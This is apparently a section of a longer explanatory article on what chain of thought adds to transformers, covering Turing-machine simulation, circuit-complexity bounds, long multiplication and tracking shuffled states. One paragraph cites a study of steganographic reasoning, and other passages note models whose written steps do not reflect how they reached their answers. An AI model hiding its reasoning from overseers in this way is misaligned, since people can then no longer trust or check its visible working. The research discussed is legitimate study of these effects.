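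### Running a Turing machine in text

For the shuffles, the whole state fits into one token. General computation needs a memory that can grow, and a transformer can store it only in the text. The standard model of such computation is a Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table gives a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move the head.

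In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. It never copies out the tape. Each token records only what changed: the new state, the symbol written and the move. To produce the next token, the model needs the current state, which is in the last token, and the symbol under the head, which it has to reconstruct. Kolaitis and Sengupta break this down into three operations:

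1. Add up all the moves so far to find where the head is.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in the same place.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote there.

If the head has never been in that place, the symbol comes from the original input, or the cell is blank.

The first two operations run into a technical problem. An attention head computes averages, so after ten steps a head at position 2 appears as 2/10. When the machine was at the same position after four steps, the position appeared as 2/4. The model has to recognise these as the same place. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution uses *layer normalisation*, a standard part of transformers that rescales a vector to a fixed length. They define

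φ(*x*, *y*) = layer_norm(*x*, *y*, −*x*, −*y*)

and apply it to the pair (position/*i*, 1/*i*), where *i* is the step number. After ten steps this pair is (0.2, 0.1), and after four steps it is (0.5, 0.25). Both point in the same direction as (2, 1), so they become identical once rescaled. The product φ*q* · φ*k* of two rescaled positions equals 1 only if *q* = *k*, and an attention head can use this to find the matching step.

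In this construction, the trace fully carries out the procedure. The step function consists of a lookup and a table of rules, the table also determines every next step, and later steps depend on everything written earlier. The construction requires a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation and attention that averages over exactly the best-matching positions. Real models use softmax attention, which spreads some weight over every position. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that softmax transformers with log precision can also simulate any Turing machine, so the result doesn't depend on the idealised attention.

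### How simple a step can be

Written steps may not require a full transformer. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors Are Universal Learners* (2024), Eran Malach studied *linear* predictors, which have no layers and no attention. A linear predictor scores each candidate for the next token by adding up weights, one for each token already in the text, and picks the candidate with the highest total. Malach proved that, given suitable traces to learn from, linear predictors can approximate anything that a Turing machine computes efficiently. The remark about linear predictors in the LessWrong discussion is based on this result.

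The shuffles show how written steps help such a predictor. It can't compute the next row directly for every row and instruction, such as "ACDEB" from "BACDE" and *move*, because the effect of an instruction depends on the row, and a sum of separate weights for the two can't always capture that. But it can first write a token that stands for the combination "BACDE, *move*". This token scores two points, one for the row and one for the instruction, while every other combination scores at most one. The next row then depends only on that token, which a linear predictor can handle.

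Malach defines the *length complexity* of a function as the number of intermediate tokens needed to compute it. A weaker predictor can often compensate by writing more of these tokens. Very simple steps can therefore combine into algorithms for many tasks besides column addition.

Two conditions limit what the theorem implies about language models. The training traces must contain the correct intermediate steps, so whoever writes them must already know a procedure. The predictor also has separate weights for each position in the text, so what it learns at one length doesn't automatically carry over to longer inputs.

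In all these constructions, every step is correct. If a bag of heuristics instead got each shuffle right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no corrections, it would get through a list of 1,000 shuffles without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. Simple steps are enough only if they are very rarely wrong or if later steps correct the errors.

### How short a chain can be

Some problems need long chains of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a Turing machine can simulate *t* written steps of a transformer on an input of length *n* in roughly *t*² + *n*² time, since each new token attends to all the earlier ones. A problem that takes a Turing machine at least *n*⁴ steps therefore takes a transformer at least about *n*² written tokens, whatever its parameters.

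Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that raising the permitted number of steps from *r* to *r*^(1+ε) makes more problems solvable, for any *r* of at least *n* and any ε above zero. For example, some problems need more than *n* steps but no more than *n*^1.01.

Le and colleagues start from the classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when given more time. Translating between Turing machines and transformers gives a crude version for chains of thought, in which *t*⁹ steps can solve more problems than *t* steps. To show that a smaller increase can also help, they assume that it never does. They pad the input with filler symbols, which makes a long computation short relative to the input's new length, and apply the assumption to the padded input. Each repetition extends the assumption to a higher power of *t*, until it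 contradicts the crude version.

This also shows, without relying on any conjecture, that a transformer of this kind can solve some problems only with written steps. It can do at least as much with *n* steps as with none, and strictly more with *n*^1.01 steps than with *n*. The shuffles are not known to be among these problems, since they need only about *n* steps, and the problems that the proof supplies are artificial.

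Bounds also exist for specific tasks. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite work by Bavandpour and colleagues on transformers in which each attention head reads just one position. To decide whether a string has an even number of 1s, such a model needs a chain roughly as long as the string. Heads that can average over many positions can count the 1s in a single pass, so how much a model must write depends on both the problem and how its attention works.

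### Looped layers and hidden thoughts

These proofs don't require the steps to be readable. The written token matters because it lets the result of one pass influence the next, and other designs can do this without text.

In *recurrent depth*, the model runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If the number of repetitions is fixed, the model is still a network of fixed depth, and it stays in TC0. If the number can grow with the input, about log *n* repetitions are enough for a list of *n* shuffles, because each repetition can merge neighbouring shuffles at every position at once. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this for all finite automata in a later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). A written chain of the same length would add almost nothing, because each written step adds only one token, while each repetition updates the vectors at all positions.

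Another design, often called *latent thought*, feeds the network's final vector back in as the next input, in place of a token. A vector can hold more information than a token, so such a chain might need fewer steps. But each pass still takes only polynomial time, so polynomially many passes can solve only problems in P, all of which can already be solved with polynomially many written steps.

Meaningless filler differs from both. If a model must write a row of dots before it answers, every dot is known in advance, so the dots only make the input longer. A polynomial number of them makes the computation wider but no deeper, and the model remains in TC0. How much chain of thought helps therefore depends on the kind of computation it adds as well as the amount. If TC0 and NC1 differ, extra parallel work is of limited use for the shuffles, which need extra *serial* work, in which each result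 depends on the one before.

### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 are different classes, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that month that nobody knew whether TC0 is smaller than LOGSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. NC1 lies between TC0 and LOGSPACE, so proving that TC0 and NC1 differ would have answered that question.

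AI systems have since settled several famous problems in complexity theory, but this does not appear to be one of them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue from early October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none separates these two classes. One of them is a stronger lower bound for circuits of depth three, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) extends that line of work. But these bounds concern AC0, which lacks majority gates.

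The larger results of the autumn don't help separate TC0 from NC1 either. That would require a proof that some problem in NC1 has no shallow circuit of polynomial size, whereas the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a faster algorithm for a family of logic problems, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The November proof that VP ≠ VNP rules out only small algebraic circuits, which add and multiply. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that the proof doesn't imply the corresponding statement about Boolean circuits and provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, obtains a bound for Boolean circuits, but it shows only that certain problems need more than linearly many gates. A separation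 would need a bound larger than any polynomial for circuits of fixed depth.

In November, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) still called TC0 ≠ NC1 the standard conjecture, so the limit on composing shuffles in a single pass remains conditional on it. If the two classes turned out to be equal, shallow circuits could compose the shuffles, and the clearest theoretical case for a linear number of written steps would disappear.

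In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit on transformers without relying on the conjecture. Their task is a chain of table lookups, each using the result of the one before. A transformer with *L* layers can't follow *L* such lookups unless its width grows as some power of the input length. The exponent is tiny and shrinks quickly as layers are added, so the bound excludes models of realistic size only on astronomically long inputs. The proof also relies on each position in a language model reading only earlier text. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that similar bounds for transformers without this restriction would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

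### From possible models to trained ones

The TC0 bound implies that any fixed model must eventually fail as the list of shuffles grows, but it doesn't give the length at which failure starts. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so if one round of merging took two layers, a network of that depth could in principle compose about 65,000 shuffles without writing anything. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* also points out that a bound of this kind does not establish why a model makes errors on finite inputs. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), for example, small trained transformers, including a looped one, were exactly right on at most 14.4% of lists of 40 five-object shuffles, and the bound can't explain failures on lists that short.

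Training is a more likely cause. The theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but training has to find them from examples, and it may instead produce an easier method that works at the lengths in those examples. This gap between what is possible and what is learned affects the positive results as much as the negative ones. A transformer that writes its steps could run any polynomial-time algorithm, but that doesn't show that a particular trace comes from one.

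Correct answers can also mislead, because a model may not have used the steps it wrote. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) tested models on keeping a running total modulo a small number and on following a ball under five cups as the cups change places. Running totals are in TC0, so a model may compute them in parallel and write down the intermediate totals without depending on them. The five-cup game is as hard as the shuffles. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed transformer must write down intermediate positions to solve it on long enough sequences. Correct answers on long cup games are therefore better evidence than correct running totals that the model uses what it writes.

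Ordinary arithmetic is on the easy side of this line. Circuits of fixed depth can add two numbers of any length, and with majority gates they can also multiply them. So the models that Nye and colleagues trained to add without a scratchpad failed at something the theory allows in a single pass. The theory also doesn't predict that models need written steps for long multiplication. If they do, the reason must be their size or what they learn in training.

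## Multiplying long numbers with and without written steps

In theory, a transformer can do long multiplication in a single pass, but language models failed at it for years. On long enough numbers, they failed even when they wrote out their working. Researchers have since trained small models to multiply without written steps by first teaching them the written method and then removing the steps.

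### Why the middle digits are hard

To multiply 3,846 by 7,259 by hand, we multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other. This gives sixteen small products, each belonging in one column of the answer. For example, the 8 stands for hundreds and the 5 for tens, so 8 × 5 = 40 goes in the thousands column. Starting from the right, we then add up each column, write down the last digit of the total, and carry the rest to the next column.

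| Column | Products | Sum | Carried in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6×9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 |
| Tens | 6×5, 4×9 | 66 | 5 | 71 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 6×2, 4×5, 8×9 | 104 | 7 | 111 | 1 |
| Thousands | 6×7, 4×2, 8×5, 3×9 | 117 | 11 | 128 | 8 |
| Ten thousands | 4×7, 8×2, 3×5 | 59 | 12 | 71 | 1 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×7, 3×2 | 62 | 7 | 69 | 9 |
| Millions | 3×7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 7 |
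| Ten millions | – | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The answer is 27,918,114. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0, the total in column *k* is

*t*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ (over all *i* + *j* = *k*) + ⌊*t*ₖ₋₁ / 10⌋,

and the digit in that column is the remainder of *t*ₖ after division by 10.

The 8 in the thousands column depends on ten of the sixteen products, four directly and six through the carry. A digit can also affect a column where it has no product. The last digit of 3,846 has no product in the ten-thousands column, but changing it from 6 to 7 changes the digit in that column from 1 to 2. Addition is much easier in this respect, since each column has only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1.

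The digits at the ends of the answer are easier to guess. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, measured this with *relative information gain*, the share of the uncertainty about an output digit that disappears once we know certain input digits:

(H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)) / H(*Y*),

where H is entropy, *Y* the output digit and *X* the input digits. For two four-digit numbers, their last digits settle the last digit of the product completely, and their first digits remove 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit. But the same pairs remove only about 10% of the uncertainty about the next digit in. A model can therefore get the ends right with simple rules and still have no way to find the middle.

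Written steps remove most of this difficulty. A model can write 3,846 × 9 = 34,614 and 3,846 × 50 = 192,300, add them to get 226,914, and continue with the other two rows. Each token then depends on only a few digits.

### The models of 2023 and 2024

When Dziri and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in early 2023, the models got 55% and 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, compared answers with and without written steps on longer numbers, with five examples in the prompt:

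| Digits in each number | GPT-3.5, no steps | GPT-3.5, written steps | GPT-4, no steps | GPT-4, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 43% | 4% | 77% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 44% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Written steps helped a lot with four- and five-digit numbers but not with longer ones. Dziri and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by two, without steps. The model became nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Fine-tuning it with full scratchpads, on problems of up to three digits by two, had the same result. They also trained far past the point where accuracy stopped improving, at a cost of $90,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems.

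They concluded that the model was matching fragments of computation it had seen before. To test this, they treated each scratchpad as a graph in which every intermediate value is a node, linked to the values used to compute it. For each node, they counted how often the full computation leading to it appeared in the training data. Computations from correctly solved problems appeared much more often than those from problems the model got wrong. On this account, the model recalls single steps and joins familiar sequences of them, and it fails when a problem needs an unfamiliar sequence.

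This is a correlation, and common fragments may be easier. The scratchpads provide stronger evidence. On products of four digits by two, a size not included in training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after a scratchpad with at least one error. The model can't have reached those answers just by following its written steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it remembered many products from pretraining, but they couldn't check without access to GPT-3's activations.

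They also argued that long chains are bound to fail, since even rare errors accumulate over many steps, as in the example of the 1,000 shuffles. But training can make errors very rare. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, to write out nine-digit by nine-digit multiplication. It used 246 tokens of working per problem, and its accuracy rounded to 100%. If any wrong token spoils the answer, fewer than about one token in 50,000 was wrong. GPT-3 lacked a procedure that carried over to sizes it had not practised, which is what separates an algorithm from a well-drilled routine.

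### What models can do now

Several current models can now multiply four-digit numbers without written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 such problems each, with ten examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these scores, because they could not control how each provider runs its models. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through a provider and 90.6% on the researchers' own machines. Even so, all of these scores are well above the 4% that GPT-4 got in 2024.

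On longer numbers, reasoning still made a large difference in 2025. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models that did not reason did very poorly on multiplication, and none scored above 60% on a measure of roughly how many significant digits are right before the first error. Results improved only when models could reason at length, using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation, far more than the written method needs. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out hidden tool use by the proprietary ones.

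*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, evaluates models five times on each of seven products, from 12 × 12 to the product of two nine-digit numbers. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. No model had solved the largest product in May 2025, but part of the improvement may be spurious. JavaScript had rounded that product in the original answer key, so the test could have marked a correct answer wrong.

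Models that write out a multiplication also have to choose a method. In the 2025 round of that test, o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to simplify the calculation. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured such preferences by giving models the opening lines of different methods and checking what probability the models assigned to each. The models favoured splitting a number into parts over working in columns or rounding and correcting. Training a model towards one method made it less accurate, perhaps because it was already good at choosing a method to suit the problem.

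A model can also choose the right steps and get one of them wrong. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79. It writes the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but adds them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898 and gives 4,858 as its answer. In the GPT-3 cases, by contrast, the answer was right although the working was wrong. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B got the same problem right.

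### What wrong answers suggest about the method

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) offers some support for the fragment-matching account, at least in small models. The smaller Qwen2.5 models were much more likely to get a product right if it appeared often in a large collection of web text. Larger models made more orderly mistakes, such as missing the answer by exactly 10 or 20, and had more trouble with carries. According to the paper, this suggests that larger models use something closer to long multiplication.

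The difficulty with carries fits that interpretation, but errors of exactly ten are weak evidence for it, because a model that looked up the last digit and roughly estimated the size of the answer would make the same errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to add two-digit numbers this way.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found a different pattern in small models tested on 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the lower digits wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one. Higher digits were more often off by one, as if the model had missed a carry. These models seem to track a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, and ordinary long multiplication has no step that would produce this. It would make sense if the models stored numbers on circles of different periods, as other models do when they add,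 and read the circle of period 2 more reliably than the rest.

### Taking the steps away

Deng and colleagues asked whether a model could learn from written steps and then multiply without them. They start with a model that writes out its full working, then gradually remove the working as training continues. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360. The model writes the units digit of each number first, so each carry goes to the next digit it writes.

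| Stage | What the model writes before the answer "8 0 4" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | nothing |

If *x* is the problem, *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ the working and *y* the answer, then after the removal of *s* tokens the training minimises

−log P(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*).

At each stage, the model has to compute internally the part of the working it can no longer write, but it can still write the rest. The removal has to be gradual. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens from the start of the working in each pass through the training data, and removing sixteen worked less well. Removing tokens from the end also worked less well.

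The results for GPT-2 Small were:

| Digits in each number | Trained without steps | Writes its steps | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

The first and last columns show results for the same network, answering under the same conditions. The network therefore had enough layers and parameters for nine-digit multiplication, but training on problems and answers alone did not produce the right parameter values. On nine-digit numbers, the model that wrote no steps was almost as accurate as the one that did, and eleven times faster.

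The earlier *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained one model to predict the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. With GPT-2 Small, this method reached 97% on four-digit products but only 10% on five-digit ones. Gradual removal also has limits. At eleven digits, GPT-2 Small still had to write some of the steps. On the school word problems of GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 38% when trained without steps, 51% after their gradual removal and 68% when it wrote them. Word problems may be harder to learn to solve without written steps because each needs a different plan, while multiplication follows a fixed routine.

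Writing the answer one digit at a time from the right still helps these models, because each digit gets its own forward pass and later passes can read the earlier digits. But the answer doesn't include the small products or the carries, so the model must compute those internally.

### Where the products go

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined the internals of a model trained this way. The model had two layers with four attention heads each, the smallest network that could learn four-digit multiplication through gradual removal of the written steps. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 examples, and it got every test problem right. The same network trained only on problems and answers got about 1% right, and so did one with twelve layers.

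The successful model uses its attention heads to store pairs of digits and retrieve them later. To write the hundreds digit of 3,846 × 7,259, for example, it needs 8 × 9, 4 × 5 and 6 × 2, plus the carry from the tens. Heads in the first layer collect these pairs while the model processes the problem. At the position of the 9, they attend to the 8 and the 9. At the position of the 2, one head attends to the 4 and the 5 and another to the 6 and the 2. Later, at the position of the first answer digit, they collect the two pairs for the tens column. When the model writes the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer attend to these positions and retrieve the stored pairs. Bai and colleagues traced similar attention trees for every answer digit.

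An attention head can only mix vectors, so its output for two digits is roughly

α*A*ᵢ + (1 − α)*B*ⱼ,

where *A*ᵢ and *B*ⱼ are vectors for the digits and α is the share of attention that goes to the first. This isn't yet their product, but it tells the rest of the network which two digits to multiply. The model also places the ten digits on circles of periods 10, 5 and 2, much as larger models do when they add.

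The researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit to test whether the model uses distant digits. In the successful model, the middle output digits responded to the inputs they should depend on, but many of these dependencies were missing in the ordinary model. A linear probe could also read the column total *t*ₖ far more accurately from the successful model's activations than from the ordinary model's.

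With ordinary training, the model first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit, and then the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leftmost, which are also the ones that simple rules about the ends of the numbers can't supply.

Bai and colleagues then found a way to teach the same small network without any written steps. They added a second training target, which required two of the heads in the second layer to predict the column total at each digit:

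*L* = *L*(next token) + λ*L*(column total),

where λ sets the weight of the extra target. Accuracy rose to 99%. The column totals are themselves intermediate results, though, so this training still taught the procedure, just not as text. Nor does ordinary training always fail. Deng and colleagues list a model with 2 billion parameters, MathGLM-2B, that gets 95% of four-digit products right without written steps.

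*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distant dependencies come from writing numbers in a line. If we lay out the small products in a grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters can do it by applying one local rule repeatedly. This is a fair point about multiplication, but language models read numbers in a line, so they still have to handle the distant dependencies.

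Training can move an algorithm from the written trace into the model's weights. When a model writes out column addition and looks up each pair of digits, the algorithm is on the page and its individual steps are heuristics inside the network. Bai and colleagues' model began by writing its partial products, but by the end of training it collected the same pairs of digits internally and combined them column by column. This internal procedure isn't an algorithm in the strict sense, since the researchers trained and tested the model on numbers of one length, but it is far more organised than the bags of heuristics that Llama 3 uses for short sums. We can't assume that GPT-5.5 multiplies four-digit numbers in this way, because the evidence for GPT-5.5 concerns only its answers.

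### A proof for a simpler task

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that gradual removal works in an idealised case where the task is *k-parity*. The input is a list of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at *k* fixed positions, which the model has to discover.

Learning this from problems and answers alone is very hard. An earlier theorem shows that training with slightly imprecise gradients does barely better than guessing unless the number of training steps or examples grows faster than any polynomial in *n*. Written steps make the task much easier. With *k* = 8, the chain multiplies the eight relevant numbers in four pairs, then the four results in two pairs, and then the last two results. These steps form a three-level tree, and the model can learn each pair separately.

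Huang and colleagues remove one level of the tree at a time. At first the model receives all the intermediate products, and its first layer learns to compute the lowest level. They then replace that level with blanks, and the second layer learns the next level from what the first layer now computes. After log₂ *k* stages, the model gives the answer in one forward pass. The number of examples it needs is polynomial in *n*, as it is for a model that writes its steps.

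The transformer in the proof is much simpler than a real one. Each layer has one attention head, whose attention weights depend only on position. A fixed function that turns the average of two inputs into their product replaces the trained MLP. The researchers also restrict which positions each level can read, control by hand how information passes between layers, and round the attention weights to whole numbers after each training step. The blanks stay in the text, so the model keeps working space that Deng and colleagues' models lose. The proof therefore doesn't cover multiplication or GPT-2, but it shows that written steps can help a model find a solution that it later runs without them.

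It also suggests which procedures a network can learn to do without written steps. The *k* − 1 written steps fit into log₂ *k* layers because steps on the same level of the tree don't depend on each other. If every step needed the result of the one before, and the model found no shortcut, each would need its own layer. In long multiplication, the small products don't depend on each other, which may be how 246 tokens of working fitted into the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small.

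## Tracking a changing state

A network can do much of long multiplication in parallel, but in other tasks every step depends on the result of the previous one. *State tracking* means keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes, such as the variables a program overwrites as it runs or the locations of people moving between rooms in a story. In the simplest case, *parity*, the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Shuffles of five objects are among the hardest cases, because a model of fixed depth probably can't compose arbitrarily long lists of them in a single pass.

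### Four shuffles by hand

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) write each shuffle of five objects as five digits, which give the new position of each object in turn. For example, 42315 moves the first object to fourth position and the fourth to first, and leaves the others where they are. Suppose the row ABCDE goes through that shuffle and three more.

| Shuffle | Effect | Row afterwards | Parity |
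|---|---|---|---|
| 42315 | Exchanges the first and fourth objects | DBCAE | odd |
| 12534 | Sends the third object to the end | DBAEC | even |
| 21345 | Exchanges the first two objects | BDAEC | odd |
| 23451 | Brings the last object to the front | CBDAE | even |

The third column follows the row one shuffle at a time. Another way is to combine the shuffles before applying any of them. The first shuffle sends the first object to fourth place, and the second sends whatever is in fourth place to third, so together they send the first object to third place. Doing this for every object gives 32514 for the first pair of shuffles and 32451 for the second pair. Those two combine into 42135, which turns ABCDE into CBDAE, as before. This method takes two rounds instead of four steps.

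The last column gives part of the answer with almost no work. A shuffle is odd if it takes an odd number of two-object swaps, and even otherwise. The list has two odd shuffles, so the overall shuffle is even. This rules out half of the 120 possible orders but doesn't determine which of the other 60 is right.

### Shortcuts through the layers

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a *shortcut* as a solution with far fewer layers than the input has items. It proves that transformers have a shortcut for every finite automaton, because they can combine neighbouring changes in rounds, as described above. Many automata can be broken down into counters that wrap round and memory cells that hold the last value written to them, and for these a fixed number of layers is enough at any input length. One layer can compute parity. An attention head that attends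 evenly to the whole string finds the share of 1s, and the MLP converts this into odd or even.

To see whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. The models had to give the state after every input without reading their own earlier outputs. The table shows the share of states that the best model from 20 training runs got right.

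| Task | 2 layers | 5 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Shuffles of three objects | 27.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffles of four objects | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72.5% | 99.9% |
| Shuffles of five objects | 11.8% | 26.0% | 51.8% | 99.9% |

A network with 16 layers can't have used a separate layer for each of 100 shuffles, so the successful models must have learned some kind of shortcut. However, the figures are favourable, because typical runs did much worse than the best one on the harder tasks and the score includes the easy states near the start of each list.

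Shuffles of three or four objects have a fixed-depth shortcut and shuffles of five probably don't, but the difference is hard to see at this length. Models needed almost as many layers for four objects as for five. When Liu and colleagues allowed only even shuffles, models needed fewer layers for five objects than for four. They caution that the larger task also gives the model more informative training labels, so the tasks differ in more than whether a shortcut exists.

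The shortcuts were also fragile. On parity, accuracy fell when the test strings had a different proportion of 1s from the training strings, and models did worse on counts of 1s that were rare in training. We would expect this if a model counts the 1s and has learned whether each familiar count is odd or even. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a state from one input to the next, made no mistakes in either test.

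Training also depended on access to the intermediate states. When Liu and colleagues hid many of them from the training data for five-object shuffles, transformers could fail to find a good solution, while the LSTM still found one. Bai and colleagues' small multiplication network also needed intermediate results in its training.

### A tree, or parity first

Li, Guo and Andreas looked inside transformers that had learned such shortcuts. They mostly fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open model, on lists of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Again, the model had to give the state after every shuffle.

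They used a form of activation patching with two lists that differ only in the first shuffle. They ran the model on one list and, in a single layer, replaced the activations at the first few positions with those from the other list. Then they counted how many positions they had to replace to get the other list's answer. If the model applied one shuffle per layer, this number would grow by one with each layer. If it combined neighbouring stretches in a tree, the number would roughly double with each layer, because information about the first shuffle would move towards the end of the list in increasingly long jumps.

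The number grew in the doubling pattern, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model followed the row step by step. The models fell into two groups. One behaved as if it used the tree alone. The other worked out the parity of the final order in its early layers, then used a tree to find the rest of the answer.

Probes could recover the parity from the early layers of the parity-first models. With three objects, a probe for the full order gave the correct order a probability of about a third in these layers, since three of the six orders have the correct parity. These models also had attention heads that attended almost only to odd shuffles, whose number determines the parity. The tree models had no such heads, and probes could recover the parity only from the last layer, if at all.

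It is less clear how the parity-first models find the rest of the answer. For three objects, their activations form a triangular prism, with parity varying along its length and three clusters around it. For five objects, the clusters mostly reflect where the first object has gone, which does not determine the full order. Li and colleagues suspect that this part of the mechanism is brittle and may rely on heuristics or memorisation.

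Changing only the order of the training examples could change which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the tree method if they had already been trained on ordinary language, and the parity-first method if they started from random parameters. Li and colleagues could push models towards the parity-first method by training them on parity beforehand.

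Both kinds of model were near-perfect up to roughly the length of their training lists and then failed abruptly. The tree models generally stayed accurate for longer. In the parity-first models, the parity stayed correct for some distance after the full order had gone wrong. In a test with five GPT-2 models and three objects, the tree models could handle 50 shuffles after training on 25, but the parity-first models couldn't.

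Pythia-160M has 12 layers, enough for a perfect tree to cover 2¹² = 4,096 shuffles, so depth doesn't explain where these failures begin. The trained models had the structure of a general method, but its parts apparently didn't work at every length. Li and colleagues also caution that a different mechanism could produce the same patterns, so their tests could miss details of the real one.

### Fetching the next input

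When the model writes each state down, it needs only the last state and the next input:

*s*ₜ = *F*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).

The last state is easy to find because the model has just written it. Finding the right input is harder because it lies somewhere in the middle of the list. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) showed how a very small transformer does this. They trained a model with two layers and one attention head per layer on lists of up to 32 inputs followed by the correct states.

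Suppose the task is parity and the input is 1 0 1 1, so the states are 1, 1, 0, 1. The inputs are at positions 1 to 4, an end-of-input marker is at position 5, and the model has just written the second state at position 7.

1. The first attention head finds the marker, at position 5.
2. The first MLP works out which input comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second head fetches the input at position 3, which is a 1.
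4. The second MLP combines it with the last state, also a 1, and the model writes 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an *iteration head*. It was clearly visible in the trained model's attention. Accuracy stayed perfect when they blocked all other information flow through the attention heads, but fell almost to chance when they removed either head's focus.

The same arrangement works for any rule *F*, because only the last step depends on it. To test this, the researchers trained a model to copy its input and then retrained only the second MLP on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. In this network, one set of parts selects what to process next and another computes the result. The separation was less complete in other cases, where the second head and the output layer also helped compute *F*.

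Written states helped a lot on another task, in which the model multiplies the last state by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 11. But on parity, narrow models did better without written steps at lengths up to 32. Adding up 32 bits was easier for them than working out which input to fetch. Even a one-layer model learned to write correct parity states, although it has no second head to fetch inputs. A correct list of states therefore doesn't prove that the model computed each one from the last.

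### Neurons for sixty states

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied larger models on harder automata. They trained transformers with GPT-2's architecture on three tasks, each with 60 states. The hardest task was tracking even shuffles of five objects, and the easiest was addition modulo 60.

Only transformers that wrote out the states and recurrent networks such as the LSTM learned these tasks on long lists. Transformers that answered without writing out the states failed as the lists grew. Looped transformers and transformers with meaningless pause tokens handled somewhat longer lists before they also failed.

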